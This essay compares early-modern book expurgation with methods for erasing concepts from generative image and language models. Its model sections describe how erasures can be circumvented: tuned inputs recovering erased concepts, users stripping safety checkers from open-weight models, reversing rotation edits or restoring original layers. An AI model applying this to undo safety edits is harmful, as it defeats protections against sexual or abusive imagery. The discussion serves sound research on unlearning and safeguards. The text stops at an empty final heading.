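# What historical expurgation teaches about erasing content from generative models

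## What expurgation was and how it was done

Expurgation means removing or altering chosen passages of a work so that the rest can circulate. Catholic censors in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Europe did this routinely, using printed lists of passages and officials who signed the corrected copies. Rulers, schools and private owners have also expurgated books for their own reasons. Developers of generative models (AI systems that produce new text, images, sound or video after learning from many examples) now do something similar when they try to remove one subject or person from a model and leave the rest working. The record for books is much longer, and much of it is still visible because the ink censors used to cover a line usually remains on the page.

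Expurgation was one of several ways to control what people read. Another was prohibition, the banning of a whole work or author. Authorities in Louvain, for example, confiscated and burned Martin Luther's books from 1520. An Antwerp printer issued a Dutch translation of Luther's main work on the Eucharist under a false name in 1528, and only one copy survives, according to *Heresy and Error* (White and Howdeshell, 2010), the catalogue of an exhibition of censored books. Under licensing, an official read a text before it was printed and could refuse permission to publish it. In 1643 church authorities in England prevented John Milton from getting a licence for an essay in favour of divorce. He answered with *Areopagitica*, a defence of unlicensed printing, which he published without a licence. Authors and printers who expected trouble also censored themselves. In copies of a 1546 Geneva Bible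 meant for France, Jean Calvin's preface appeared without his name and the title page gave neither printer nor city, though somebody overlooked a note to the reader in the New Testament that still had Calvin's name on it.

Expurgation is normally applied to a book already in print, and the book stays in use. A Spanish censor working from a 1747 list corrected a copy of Pedro Mexía's history of the Roman emperors by deleting only one passage, an old legend that Constantine had cured his leprosy by washing in the blood of infants.

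### From banned authors to banned passages

Before printing, books were few and expensive, and popes and bishops dealt with offensive ones case by case. The press and the Reformation ended this practice. Pope Leo X insisted in 1515 that church officials examine new works before they were printed, and in 1544 the University of Paris published the first formal index of prohibited books, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to Inquisition Censorship documents*. Louvain, Portugal, Venice and Spain soon had lists too.

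In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books, which banned books by author rather than by content. Marcus (2020), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, a history of medical censorship in Italy, points out that the early indexes covered even Protestants' books that had nothing to do with religion, and works that Protestants had merely edited. Leonhart Fuchs, Conrad Gessner and Janus Cornarius, Protestant physicians from northern Europe, had edited or translated many of the best new editions of the ancient Greek doctors, and Fuchs and Gessner had also written leading reference books on medicinal plants. An Italian physician who obeyed the Index therefore lost his Galen. Many physicians complained to local church officials that they could not do their work, but in 1559 the Church had no formal procedure for letting them keep a corrected copy.

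The Council of Trent, which met to settle the Catholic response to the Reformation, prepared another list of banned books, which Rome published in 1564. Putnam (1906), in *The censorship of the Church of Rome*, judged it the papal index with the widest and longest influence. White and Howdeshell count 610 authors banned outright, 69 more with particular works banned, and 297 banned anonymous titles, all without explanation. But the list came with ten general rules, several of which made it possible to permit books that the 1559 Index had banned.

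The Council of Trent's *Ten Rules Concerning Prohibited Books* kept the ban on all books by the founders and leaders of heresies, but allowed lesser heretics' books on secular subjects once Catholic theologians had examined and approved them. Translations by condemned authors were allowed if they contained nothing against sound doctrine, so in principle physicians could again use Protestant translations of Galen. Rule V allowed dictionaries, concordances and similar compilations after correction. Rule VIII stated the general principle of expurgation, that a book "whose chief contents are good" but which contained some heresy, ungodliness, divination or superstition could be read after theologians had purged it. The same rule applied to a banned author's preface or notes in someone else's acceptable book.

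Catholic indexes marked a conditionally banned book with the Latin words *donec corrigatur*, "until it is corrected". Copernicus's book on the motions of the heavens was banned this way in 1616. The phrase did not show owners which lines to correct, so the ban was in effect absolute until someone drew up the corrections.

Drawing up corrections for hundreds of titles required a standing office. Rome created one, the Congregation of the Index, in 1571 (according to Putnam) or 1572 (according to Marcus). It shared responsibility with the Roman Inquisition and the pope's theologian, the Master of the Sacred Palace, and its letters described its business as "prohibiting, permitting, correcting, and printing books". Such an office needed to produce an expurgatory index, a list of the exact passages to be struck from named books. The scholar Benito Arias Montano directed an early one, printed at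 Antwerp in 1571. The Spanish Inquisition published a far larger one in 1584, more than twice as long as the list of outright bans it had published the year before. Rome managed only one, in 1607, after the drafting went badly.

Expurgating a book took longer instructions than banning an author because the compiler had to specify where each cut started and stopped, not just write down a name. Censors using one Spanish index had to open an annotated Bible of 1584 at the notes to Psalm 16, strike note 20 from the words after "deseres animam meam" to its end, and strike all of note 22. In 1804 the Mexican Inquisition located a passage in a work of moral theology by volume, book, tract, chapter, problem, article, question and section, and gave its opening and closing words. By 1632 the Spanish index of prohibited and expurgated books had grown past a thousand pages. According to the University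 of Notre Dame account, it is doubtful that local inquisitors regularly leafed through such a volume on their visits to bookshops and ships. New books also appeared faster than anyone could revise the index. Rome kept its own Index of Prohibited Books in use until 1966.

### Correcting the copies

Somebody had to make the corrections in a printed list by hand in each copy that people already owned. The authorities expected owners to submit their books, and the censor typically signed and dated each one after correcting it. In the annotated Bible just mentioned, White and Howdeshell found the two deletions exactly where the index required them, with inscriptions naming Diego León Plaza as the Inquisition censor who had made them. Italian owners often corrected their books themselves. Davies (2021), in *Review of Forbidden knowledge*, notes that after 1607, making the official corrections became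 a standard condition of a reading licence, which gave a named person written permission to own and read prohibited books.

In *A Survey on Inquisitorial Microcensorship of Books in Portugal*, Baudry (2020) examined more than 600 surviving copies of works by various authors, one at a time, and concluded that expurgation was bureaucratic work done to instructions. He argues against earlier scholars who saw a censor's bad temper in heavy strokes of ink. The Portuguese index of 1581 ordered four cuts in the writings of the Jewish Portuguese physician Amato Lusitano, and the index of 1624 raised the number to around a hundred. Of 82 copies of his works in Portuguese libraries, 49 (about 60 per cent) show censorship. A law book of 1572 also supports Baudry's conclusion, since its deletions match the Spanish list of 1584 precisely, according to Bridwell Library's *Censorship* page.

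Other copies fit this picture less well. The Roman Index listed fifteen sermons by Girolamo Savonarola, the Florentine preacher burned in 1498. In one volume of his sermons, a censor tore out the prohibited one and then inked over several others that no edition of the Index had listed. In another volume, the three prohibited sermons are untouched, and a note records only that the Index cites them. Davies mentions bored and tired censors who gave up partway. Baudry notes that his percentages hold only for surviving copies. Probably most censors did work from the list, but many copies either never reached them or were censored carelessly.

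Expurgators often removed little. Romeiras found that expurgation of the scientific books in the Portuguese National Library was mild, with few exceptions, and mostly removed the names of Protestants, Jews, well-known humanists, and Catholics of doubtful orthodoxy.

### Blade, ink and paste

Censors usually inked over the passage, pasted blank paper over it or cut out the leaves. Occasionally they wrote in a replacement. The method determined how much of the text later readers could recover.

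Cutting out leaves was the most final method of expurgation and also the clumsiest, because it removed the text on both sides and a sermon seldom began at the top of a page. The censor who cut the seven leaves of Savonarola's seventh sermon on Ruth from a 1520 edition also removed the end of the sixth sermon and the beginning of the eighth. The gap then let damp and bookworms into the margins. Even missing text could be restored if it survived elsewhere. After someone tore the corner from a prohibited sermon on Job, a later owner or reader repaired the leaf and wrote the lost words back in.

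Ink used to censor a text could later eat through the paper or fade. Davies classes thick, indelible ink as a permanent method, along with cutting and burning, and that was no doubt right on the day the ink was applied. In a commentary on the Passover Haggadah printed in Venice in 1545 and signed by two censors in 1617, the ink has eaten a large hole in the paper. A loose scrap of text that the censors had meant to spare survives inside the book. In a 1502 chronicle at Chetham's Library in Manchester, a censor inked over every occurrence of the word "Pope", but the ink has faded so much that it now highlights the word.

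Words crossed out with thin strokes were still readable, but the strokes let the owner show an inspector that he had obeyed. Pasted slips concealed the text completely, but only until the glue failed or the owner removed them. White and Howdeshell describe a Hebrew Psalter of 1487 in which one censor inked out words in the commentary on Psalm 73 and wrote his "correct" readings in the margin. A later censor pasted paper over the whole passage. A later owner took the paper off, and the glue stains are still there. Some censors inserted blank pieces of paper, which a reader could fill in again.

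### One word in a bibliography

One entry in the Spanish Index of 1612 shows how detailed expurgation could be. In 1590 Paschal Le Coq published the *Bibliotheca medica*, a guide to medical writing that began with a list of 1,224 authors, followed by short sketches of them, many full of praise. In his sketch of Leonhart Fuchs, Le Coq wrote that the first book of Fuchs's *Paradoxes* treated "many things in a useful fashion about medicinal simples" (remedies made from one plant or substance) and about errors concerning them.

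Catholic libraries kept Le Coq's guide, which was clearly valuable, but the theologians who compiled the 1612 Index objected to its praise of Fuchs. They ordered the removal of one Latin adverb, *utiliter* ("usefully"), and a censor crossed it out in a copy now in Madrid. Readers of the corrected sentence still learn who Fuchs was, which book he wrote and what it is about, but they no longer see Le Coq's approval.

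Marcus explains why a censor would bother to delete the word "useful". For half a century Catholic physicians had defended their banned books as useful to a Christian society, and by 1612 the word had taken on a religious sense, so calling a Protestant's book useful came close to calling it pious. Most of the censors in her study crossed out Fuchs's name instead, and they too were probably not trying to keep readers ignorant. By Davies's account, Marcus thinks the line through a heretic's name marked who belonged to the Catholic community and who did not, and that nobody expected it to make readers forget him. If that is right, a deletion could succeed even when anyone could read through it, so the amount of text readers could recover is a poor measure of whether such a removal succeeded.

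### Outside the Catholic Church

The Catholic system is the best documented, but other churches expurgated books too. After breaking with Rome, Henry VIII ordered in 1538 that all mention of the papacy be removed from England's service books. In an illuminated missal of about 1418, someone inked over two words of the phrase "our father the pope" and scraped the third off the vellum. Owners of saints' lives likewise had to erase mentions of Thomas Becket, the archbishop who had stood up for the Church against an English king.

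Schools and publishers also expurgated books for younger readers. Baudry groups together the French *ad usum Delphini* editions, classical texts prepared for the heir to the throne, and the nineteenth-century practice named after the Bowdlers, who sold a Shakespeare fit for reading aloud at home. In one copy of an American school reader of 1839, somebody used heavily inked blocks to black out an entire chapter on Martin Luther's character. The Catholic bishop of New York had denounced the passage in a public lecture in 1840, arguing that such lessons exposed Catholic children to ridicule from their classmates.

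Some expurgators acted on their own authority. J. Frederick Becon of Beaumaris, the Victorian owner of a 1554 book on human reproduction, decided that its pictures of birth and newborn infants were obscene. Chetham's Library records that he hacked them out and destroyed many of the pages around them.

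## How content is removed from a generative model

A censor using the Spanish index could find note 20 to Psalm 16 because a book keeps each passage in one place. In a generative model, training converts millions of images or documents into weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces, and each example slightly changes a great many of them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers cannot look up one training example among the weights and delete it, as they could a record in a database. Instead, they can leave material out of the training data, change the weights of a finished model, or stop unwanted output while people are using it.

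### How models learn from pictures and text

Most research on erasure concerns diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. To train one, developers take an image with a caption, add random noise to it and have the model predict the noise. They repeat this with other images and amounts of noise, adjusting the model's weights each time to improve the prediction. The caption helps because a model given the word "dog" can better distinguish fur from noise. The trained model starts with pure noise and a user's prompt, then subtracts the noise it predicts, often in about 50 steps, until an image is left.

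*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), explains that the words in a prompt influence the image through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One table of weights converts the embedding into a "key" and another converts it into a "value". The model also computes a "query" for each region of the half-finished image. Where a region's query matches a word's key, the model mixes that word's value into the region. Given "a red car on a beach", the region that is turning into a car draws mainly on "red" and "car". The two tables are a convenient place to intervene because every word in the prompt passes through them.

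A language model learns from text alone. Developers give it a passage, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust its weights to make the correct token more probable. The model learns facts because they improve its predictions.

### Leaving content out of the training data

Training-data filtering happens before the model learns anything. Its best-known early test was Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers removed explicit pictures from a collection of five billion images and trained a new model on the rest, using 150,000 hours of processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared version 2.0 with version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from the old model and 417 from the new one.

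An expensive filter removed only about half the problem, partly because collections of this size are hard to filter exhaustively, as *VisualErase* (2026) points out. Another reason is that models generalise. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still have a model that can draw something very like him from what it has learned elsewhere.

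Filters on text have done better, at least for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed training text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The resulting language models scored low on tests of that knowledge but kept their general abilities. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to rank educational web pages by medical content, dropped the highest-ranked pages, which made up a fifth of the text, and trained models of up to about a billion weights on the rest. They also tried a finer filter that hides individual medical words and keeps the rest of the page, which is closer to what an expurgator did.

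Glarou and Jaggi then added reverse training steps on some of the discarded medical pages. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those pages. They measured error on test questions by how low a probability the model gave the correct answer. In their largest model, filtering alone raised the error on medical questions by 1.27 compared with an unfiltered model, while filtering with reverse steps raised it by 4.09. Error on biology questions also rose, by 0.44 and 0.59 respectively. The combination also made medical knowledge harder to train back into the model.

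All of this has to happen before or during training. A developer who finds a problem in a finished model, or receives a complaint about it, would have to train a new one. This difficulty motivated most work on concept erasure, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, style or person.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a method that needed no new images and no retraining from scratch. They took a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned it, which means training a finished model a little further. They trained it towards this target:

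E(x, c, t) → O(x, t) − η [O(x, c, t) − O(x, t)]

Here x is a half-finished image, t is the step it has reached, and c is the name of the concept to erase, such as "Van Gogh". O(x, c, t) is the noise that the original model predicts when given the name, and O(x, t) is the noise it predicts without any text. Adding the difference in brackets shifts the image towards Van Gogh, and ordinary image generation adds a multiple of it. The target subtracts it instead, and η sets how strongly. E(x, c, t) is the edited model's prediction, which training brings into line with the target.

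Suppose the original model predicts 5 for some point in the image without Van Gogh's name and 7 with it, so the name adds 2. If η is 1, the edited model learns to subtract 2 instead, predicting 3 when it gets the name. The name now moves the image away from Van Gogh.

The formula comes from the requirement that the edited model produce each image with its old probability divided by P(c | x)^η, where P(c | x) is the probability that the original model would attach the label c to image x. This makes pictures that look like a Van Gogh rarer and pictures that look nothing like one more common. Bayes' rule and a standard result connecting probabilities to noise predictions turn this requirement into the target above.

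The method needs only the concept's name because the original model's predictions provide the training targets. The copy being trained generates partly denoised images of the concept, and a frozen original predicts the noise in them with and without the name as a prompt. Training the copy on these predictions takes about a thousand small updates.

The effect of erasure depends on which weights are updated. Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention weights in ESD-x, which removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and left other painters' styles largely intact. In ESD-u they changed the other weights, which also removed traces of his style from other artists' pictures. They recommended ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

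### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, did away with training altogether. They changed only the two tables that turn words into keys and values, and they calculated the new contents directly. Write W₀ for the old table, W for the new one and c for the embedding of a concept's name. The method looks for the W that makes this total as small as possible:

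Σ (concepts to erase) ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ (concepts to preserve) ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase. For each one, vᵢ is the output the editor wants in place of the old one, and the term measures how far the new table's output is from vᵢ. To erase the style of the illustrator Kelly McKernan, for instance, the editor sets vᵢ to the old table's output for the word "art". To tone down nudity, the editor uses the output for an empty prompt. The second sum covers the concepts to preserve and adds a penalty whenever the new table's output for one of them differs from the old table's.

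Because the total is a sum of squares in W, its minimum has an exact formula:

W = (Σ vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The index i runs over the concepts to erase and j over those to preserve. A computer solves this in under a minute, however many concepts are on the two lists. An earlier method of the same kind had only a general penalty on changing the table, so an edit that made "doctor" produce more women could do the same to "teacher". The second sum lets the editor protect "teacher" by listing it as a concept to preserve.

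An expurgatory index needed to list only the passages to remove. Other text stayed on the page unless a censor cut it out along with a condemned passage. In a model, neighbouring concepts share weights, so erasing one can damage others. Whoever draws up the erasure list must therefore also decide which neighbours to protect.

### What later methods changed

A simplified example shows how erasing one concept can damage related ones. Suppose a model stored every concept as a point on a flat sheet, with the concept to be erased lying in the direction (1, 0) and a related concept at (0.8, 0.6). The related concept has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Removing the direction (1, 0) sets every first coordinate to zero, which moves the related concept to (0, 0.6). It loses 40 per cent of its length, even though it was not meant to be erased. An unrelated concept at (0, 1) stays where it was. Real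 embeddings have far more dimensions, and real methods add terms that protect related concepts.

Those terms do not always work. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compare Unified Concept Editing to fitting a straight line through scattered points, where the best line overall may pass through none of them. They prove that when a protected concept overlaps with the erased one in a certain way, the edit must disturb the protected concept by at least a corresponding fraction. Their method first builds a substitute for the erased concept out of concepts known to be safe. It then allows only changes to the table that leave the protected concepts exactly as they were.

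The guarantee covers only the concepts on the list and mixtures of them. In the two-dimensional example, an edit that sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0.8, 0.6) unchanged must move the unrelated concept from (0, 1) to about (1.33, 1), because (0, 1) is a combination of the other two points. With more dimensions, many other concepts can stay unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that erasing a concept mostly affects a small neighbourhood around it. A short list of protected concepts may therefore be enough if it contains the right ones.

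Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to erasing concepts by adding anything to the weights. They tried three changes to the cross-attention tables of a model drawing a cat. Halving all the weights made almost no difference. Rotating the whole table slightly, without changing the angles inside it, changed what the cat looked like. Rotating each part separately ruined the image. They concluded that direction carries the meaning, and their method finds the single rotation that best moves the erased concepts while keeping the others in place. It erased 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. However, a rotation destroys no information, so anyone who knew which one they had applied could reverse it.

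Several recent methods try to find the concept inside the model before editing, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A single feature often corresponds to something a person can name. An early version, SAeUron, left the autoencoder attached and switched off the relevant features each time the model generated an image. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) use the autoencoder only to guide fine-tuning. They pick the block of the network most closely tied to the concept, suppress the concept's features, record what the block would then have produced, and fine-tune that one block to produce the same output without the autoencoder.

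Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, make the filter part of the model. Newer image generators pass all the text information through one narrow layer before it reaches the part that generates the image. Kumar and colleagues replace this layer with a network trained to imitate it through separate features, then disable the features for the unwanted concept. They say the replacement cannot be detached, because the model cannot generate an image from a prompt without it. That seems right for a model released only in its edited form, but if the original is already public, a user could presumably put the old layer back.

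The number of concepts to be erased has grown too. Many methods train separate weights for each concept, which becomes unwieldy for a long list and, for celebrities, starts to damage how the model represents people in general. Tu, Li and colleagues, in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, use a language model to group the concepts under parent concepts, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird". They erase each group with one shared set of weights and keep the changes away from the directions that the parent concept uses.

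Novello and Tonello (2026) report in *Empty SPACE* that directly calculated edits are less effective on Stable Diffusion XL than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. To address this, they set 80 to 90 per cent of the cross-attention weights to zero during erasure.

### Stopping the output

Output blocking leaves the model's weights unchanged. A filter may check the prompt and refuse it, or check the finished image and withhold it. The first Stable Diffusion came with a checker that replaced images it judged unsafe with a black rectangle. Other techniques steer the model away from a concept during generation, which slows down every image. Xiahou and colleagues tested three such techniques on a fast version of Stable Diffusion and found that they added between 14 and 126 per cent to the generation time. They estimated the cost of this extra time at roughly $110 to $960 per million images.

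Blocking suits a company that runs the model on its own computers, because the company can change the filter quickly and users never get the weights. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so users can delete its filter, as they did with Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

### Deleting knowledge and suppressing it

Deletion removes knowledge from the model, while suppression leaves it there but normally keeps it out of the output. Censors had a similar choice between cutting out a leaf and drawing thin strokes through a line. Output blocking is suppression, but changes to the weights are harder to classify because they may leave the knowledge intact. After Unified Concept Editing, the name "Kelly McKernan" produces the signal that the word "art" used to produce, but the layers that turned the name's old signal into a picture are still there.

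Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an erasure can work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit redirects the model away from the concept and may leave the knowledge intact. In "destruction-based removal", the edit makes the concept improbable, so the model is still guided toward it but produces the nearest image it can. The output for the erased name does not show which has happened. A model prompted with random letters also produces a coherent picture, so a picture without a dog does not prove that the model's knowledge of dogs is gone.

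Lu and colleagues tested seven methods in several ways. In one test, they gradually strengthened the edit and watched what the model drew instead. Methods that train the model to do worse on the concept tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as expected if the concept had been destroyed. Erased Stable Diffusion gave more varied pictures. Across the tests, it and Unified Concept Editing mostly appeared to make the model avoid concepts rather than destroy them, and specially tuned inputs brought many of the erased concepts back. The inventors of Erased Stable Diffusion had claimed in 2023 that its removals were permanent, even against users who have the weights, but that claim has not held up. The more destructive methods were better at resisting attempts to recover erased concepts but did more harm to unrelated ones.

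The same distinction appears in work on language models. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) separates fine-tuning that makes the unwanted text less probable from fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse questions about it. The second kind alters the weights but aims only to change the answer. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most methods that retrain the weights against unwanted text also only suppress it, and true forgetting in large language models remains an open problem.

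Bogen and colleagues use the word "removal" only for removing the influence of particular training data. The surest way to do this is to train a new model without the data, which researchers often call the "gold standard". This guarantees only that those data don't influence the new model. A model that was never trained on a given document may still reproduce its contents using information from other documents, just as a model trained without pictures of Spiderman may still generate one.

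*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to prepare a model for later removal of content. The researchers trained a language model to store what it learned from the Harry Potter books in a separate component that they could turn off. With the component off, the model continued the first line of the first book with fluent text about a city council, and on 200 fill-in questions it scored like a model retrained without the books. Releasing the model without the component deletes whatever the component held, but only switching the component off leaves that material in the released copy. The developer also has to decide before training what someone might later want removed.

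### What deployed systems are known to use

Developers of commercial models publish much less than researchers do. For image generators, two sets of documents from 2026 show different combinations.

In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs, which makes the open-weight FLUX models, describes removal at all three points. The company says it filtered pornography and known images of child sexual abuse out of the training data for FLUX.2. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds, "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", to prevent it from generating sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. It runs filters on its own service and supplies filters to others who host the model, and the licence for its most capable open-weight models requires their use. An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models with nearly 4,000 prompts, and the company reports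 that fine-tuning cut the number of successful attacks by 77 to 98 per cent. It did not test whether users could undo the suppression by further training.

Black Forest Labs has not said how the fine-tuning works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles any of the published methods or deletes anything. The company's statement was about FLUX.2 and does not establish what its newest model, FLUX 3, does. FLUX 3 went on the European market on 16 July 2026, five months after the statement, according to an official summary of training data (Black Forest Labs, 2026). The *Training Data Disclosure* (Black Forest Labs, 2026), revised in June 2026, confirms for the FLUX family in general that the company filters training data for harmful and illegal content, but describes the data only in broad terms.

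OpenAI keeps its image models on its own servers and relies heavily on blocking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtered training data, a check that refuses some requests before they reach the image model, and a monitor that inspects the input and the finished image. In a test with prompts designed to break the rules, the main model and its safeguards produced a harmless image 77.0 per cent of the time, blocked the request or the image 21.9 per cent of the time, and let an unsafe image through 1.09 per cent of the time. For sexual content, the share blocked was 89.1 per cent. Some of those blocks happen before the model generates an image, so the figure does not measure what the weights could produce.

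OpenAI does not mention erasing concepts from the weights of Images 2.5. It may not do so, or it may not have disclosed it. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which has a separate card on the company's *Deployment safety* page. As of late 2026, both companies document training-data filtering and output blocking, but only Black Forest Labs documents concept erasure in the weights, for FLUX.2, and it does not give the method.

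## Who writes the list of what is removed

Removing content involves three powers, often held by different people. The first is the power to name the categories of unacceptable content, such as heresy or nudity. The second is the power to choose which passages, pictures, words or people belong in each category. The third is the power to carry out the removal, by crossing out a line, editing a model's weights or running a filter.

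The people who name the categories may control less than it seems. The Council of Trent's ban on superstition affected a sentence in a medical book only after a compiler had selected that sentence and someone had crossed it out.

### Theologians judging medical books

University professors at Paris and Louvain compiled the first systematic lists of banned books. They knew the field they were judging, because most of their targets were other theologians, according to a review of Robin Vose's history of the Index in The New York Review of Books. Some of the targets were their colleagues, such as Jacques Lefèvre d'Étaples, who had translated the Bible into French.

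The Roman Index of 1559 covered more than theology. Marcus (2020), in *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books*, counts nearly six hundred authors on it, 47 of whom had trained or practised as physicians. Andrea Pasquale, physician to the Duke of Tuscany, complained that doctors were losing books they had studied for thirty or forty years. He blamed the monks who had drawn up the Index, and thought the list would have been different if any physicians or philosophers had been present.

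Professors in Bologna were told to hand over their banned books for burning. Instead, they sent Rome a list of the "most useful and necessary authors in medicine" and pointed out that these authors' books did not deal with religion. The city's ambassador in Rome feared that by asking for so much they would get nothing, and he was nearly right. The pope's theologian refused to exempt the whole university and told doctors to apply one by one for the books they needed most. Rome kept the choice of which books to ban for itself, although the professors had wanted a say in it and had not disputed that the Church could ban heresy.

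Rome still needed people who could correct the books, and several outsiders offered plans. In 1585 William Lindanus, bishop of Roermond in the Netherlands, proposed that eight or ten men from across Europe live together in a college and correct books, because he thought the Spanish and Italian inquisitors did it carelessly. Two years later Antonio Castelvetro, a physician from Modena, addressed a more ambitious plan to the pope. Learned exiles and foreign scholars in Rome would purge the books, the new Vatican press would print the corrected versions, and printers elsewhere could reprint them only unchanged. His scheme would have cut booksellers out of the profits and put all three powers in one city, but the Church went in the opposite direction.

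### The Padua committee and the 1607 index

In the 1590s the Congregation of the Index had the dioceses draft corrections. From 1596 it asked theologians and lay professionals throughout Italy to review useful banned books together and list what to remove. Padua was the obvious place to review medical books, since its university was Europe's leading centre of medical learning.

The Padua committee produced very little. Craig Martin, reviewing Marcus, explains that owners refused to give up their books and few scholars finished the tedious work of finding passages to correct. Davies also mentions poor coordination between Rome and the local committees. Machielsen (2021), in *Forbidden Knowledge, by Hannah Marcus*, blames a medical faculty that "had better things to do". Marcus sees more deliberate resistance, with professors evading and undermining the order. These explanations could all be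 true. The people best able to correct a banned medical book were the ones who used it, and they had the most to lose by handing it over.

One professor who did help to find heresy in other people's books was the philosopher Cesare Cremonini, whom the Inquisition investigated several times for his materialist reading of Aristotle on the human soul. Machielsen calls him the only active participant from the medical faculty, while Martin counts him among a few professors who signed up. According to Davies, Marcus regards his decision as a "strategic choice" to win favour with the authorities, and it helped him when they investigated him. Martin, more cautiously, thinks Cremonini was probably hiding his real views, either from the inquisitors or from the Venetian government that ruled Padua, and that nobody may ever know his motives.

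Girolamo Rossi, a physician in Ravenna best known for his history of the city, needed no such incentive. He worked through thirteen medical books, wrote out corrections and sent them to Rome. Marcus thinks he saw this as a layman's chance to take part in reforming the Church. Scholars of his time copied good passages from their reading into notebooks, and Rossi used the same skill to collect objectionable ones. He eventually removed references to heretics from his own manuscripts.

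Despite all this work, Rossi had only a limited say in the official list. Competing offices and individual interests delayed it until Giovanni Maria Guanzelli, the Master of the Sacred Palace, pushed one through on his own in 1607. The printed index contained some of Rossi's corrections, but many others stayed in the archive. Its cuts mostly concerned astrology, demons and signs that someone was Protestant, and they left the medical content largely alone. Medical training helped with the astrology, which doctors then studied as part of their subject, but it wasn't needed to find praise for a Lutheran.

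Most of the Padua faculty stayed away, so the work fell to people with unusual reasons for doing it. Rossi was exceptionally devout, and Cremonini probably wanted protection. It is hard to know how typical either man was, but a committee of volunteers is unlikely to represent its profession. Marcus argues that physicians as a group still benefited because the Church, by asking for their advice, recognised that doctors had their own authority in medicine, separate from the clergy's though not equal to it.

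Censors often chose entries with much less thought than Rossi did. In 1575 a Vatican official wished that nobody would print anything for many years so that he could catch up. By the end of the century, according to The New York Review of Books, censors were copying titles from the catalogue of the Frankfurt Book Fair. Other books came to their attention because a reader in Brussels or Lima had taken offence.

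Censors could also interpret the categories broadly. Juan Caramuel, a seventeenth-century Spanish censor, told his colleagues to correct mistakes in grammar, mathematics and history as well as in faith.

### Kings and city governments

Some rulers did not accept that the power to censor belonged to the Church. In 1570 Philip II of Spain issued an edict for the Netherlands declaring that the authority to censor books came from the Crown, and he put his governor there, the Duke of Alva, in charge of enforcing it. But he took his main list of banned books from the Church. Bridwell Library's *Index for the Netherlands* records that the edict came with the Council of Trent's list and a supplement of banned Bibles and other books in Spanish, French and Dutch.

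Governments that made no such claim could still obstruct removals, because the Church needed their help to carry them out. When the 1559 Index appeared, the Venetian government announced that if the Inquisition wanted to burn books, it would have to buy them first. In Florence, Duke Cosimo de' Medici suggested a "fire for show" that would spare the poor booksellers. Inquisitors sometimes disagreed with each other too, and those in Mexico City banned books that their colleagues in Madrid allowed.

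### The Bowdlers' Shakespeare

Henrietta Maria and Thomas Bowdler, who were brother and sister, produced *The Family Shakespeare* without the backing of a church or a king. Their father used to read Shakespeare aloud at home, and they discovered only later that he had been skipping passages. They decided to do the same in print for families whose fathers were less skilful at leaving things out. Henrietta Maria, known as Harriet, did most of the work on the first edition, which appeared anonymously in 1807 and contained 20 plays with about a tenth of the text removed. A woman could hardly admit in public that she understood the lines she was cutting, and her brother got the credit for nearly two centuries.

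Harriet Bowdler held all three powers, and she too went beyond her categories. She set out to remove whatever might offend a religious and virtuous reader, but she also dropped scenes she found trivial or dull. Thomas put those scenes back in his edition of 1818, which covered 36 plays. On its title page he promised that he had added nothing and had left out only words unfit to be read aloud in a family. But he did reword some lines, such as Mercutio's "prick of noon" in *Romeo and Juliet*, which became the "point of noon".

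Two plays gave Bowdler particular trouble. He thought removing the adultery from *Othello* would destroy the tragedy, so he kept the story and cut the coarser language. He advised anyone who still found it unsuitable to move the book from the parlour to the cabinet. For *Measure for Measure* he first borrowed a text that the actor John Philip Kemble had prepared for the stage, and he didn't publish his own version until 1820. Guillermo Sánchez, a censor for the Spanish Inquisition, had cut the entire play out of a 1632 collected Shakespeare. Bowdler had a reason to keep it, because he wanted to sell families as much of Shakespeare as he could.

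The Bowdlers could not make anyone use their edition. It sold slowly until 1821 and 1822, when writers in two leading journals argued over it. One called it prudery, the other praised it for saving readers from awkwardness, and the publicity increased sales. Seven rival expurgated editions of Shakespeare were available by 1850 and almost fifty by 1900. Readers who wanted the complete text could buy that too.

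### Developers and researchers

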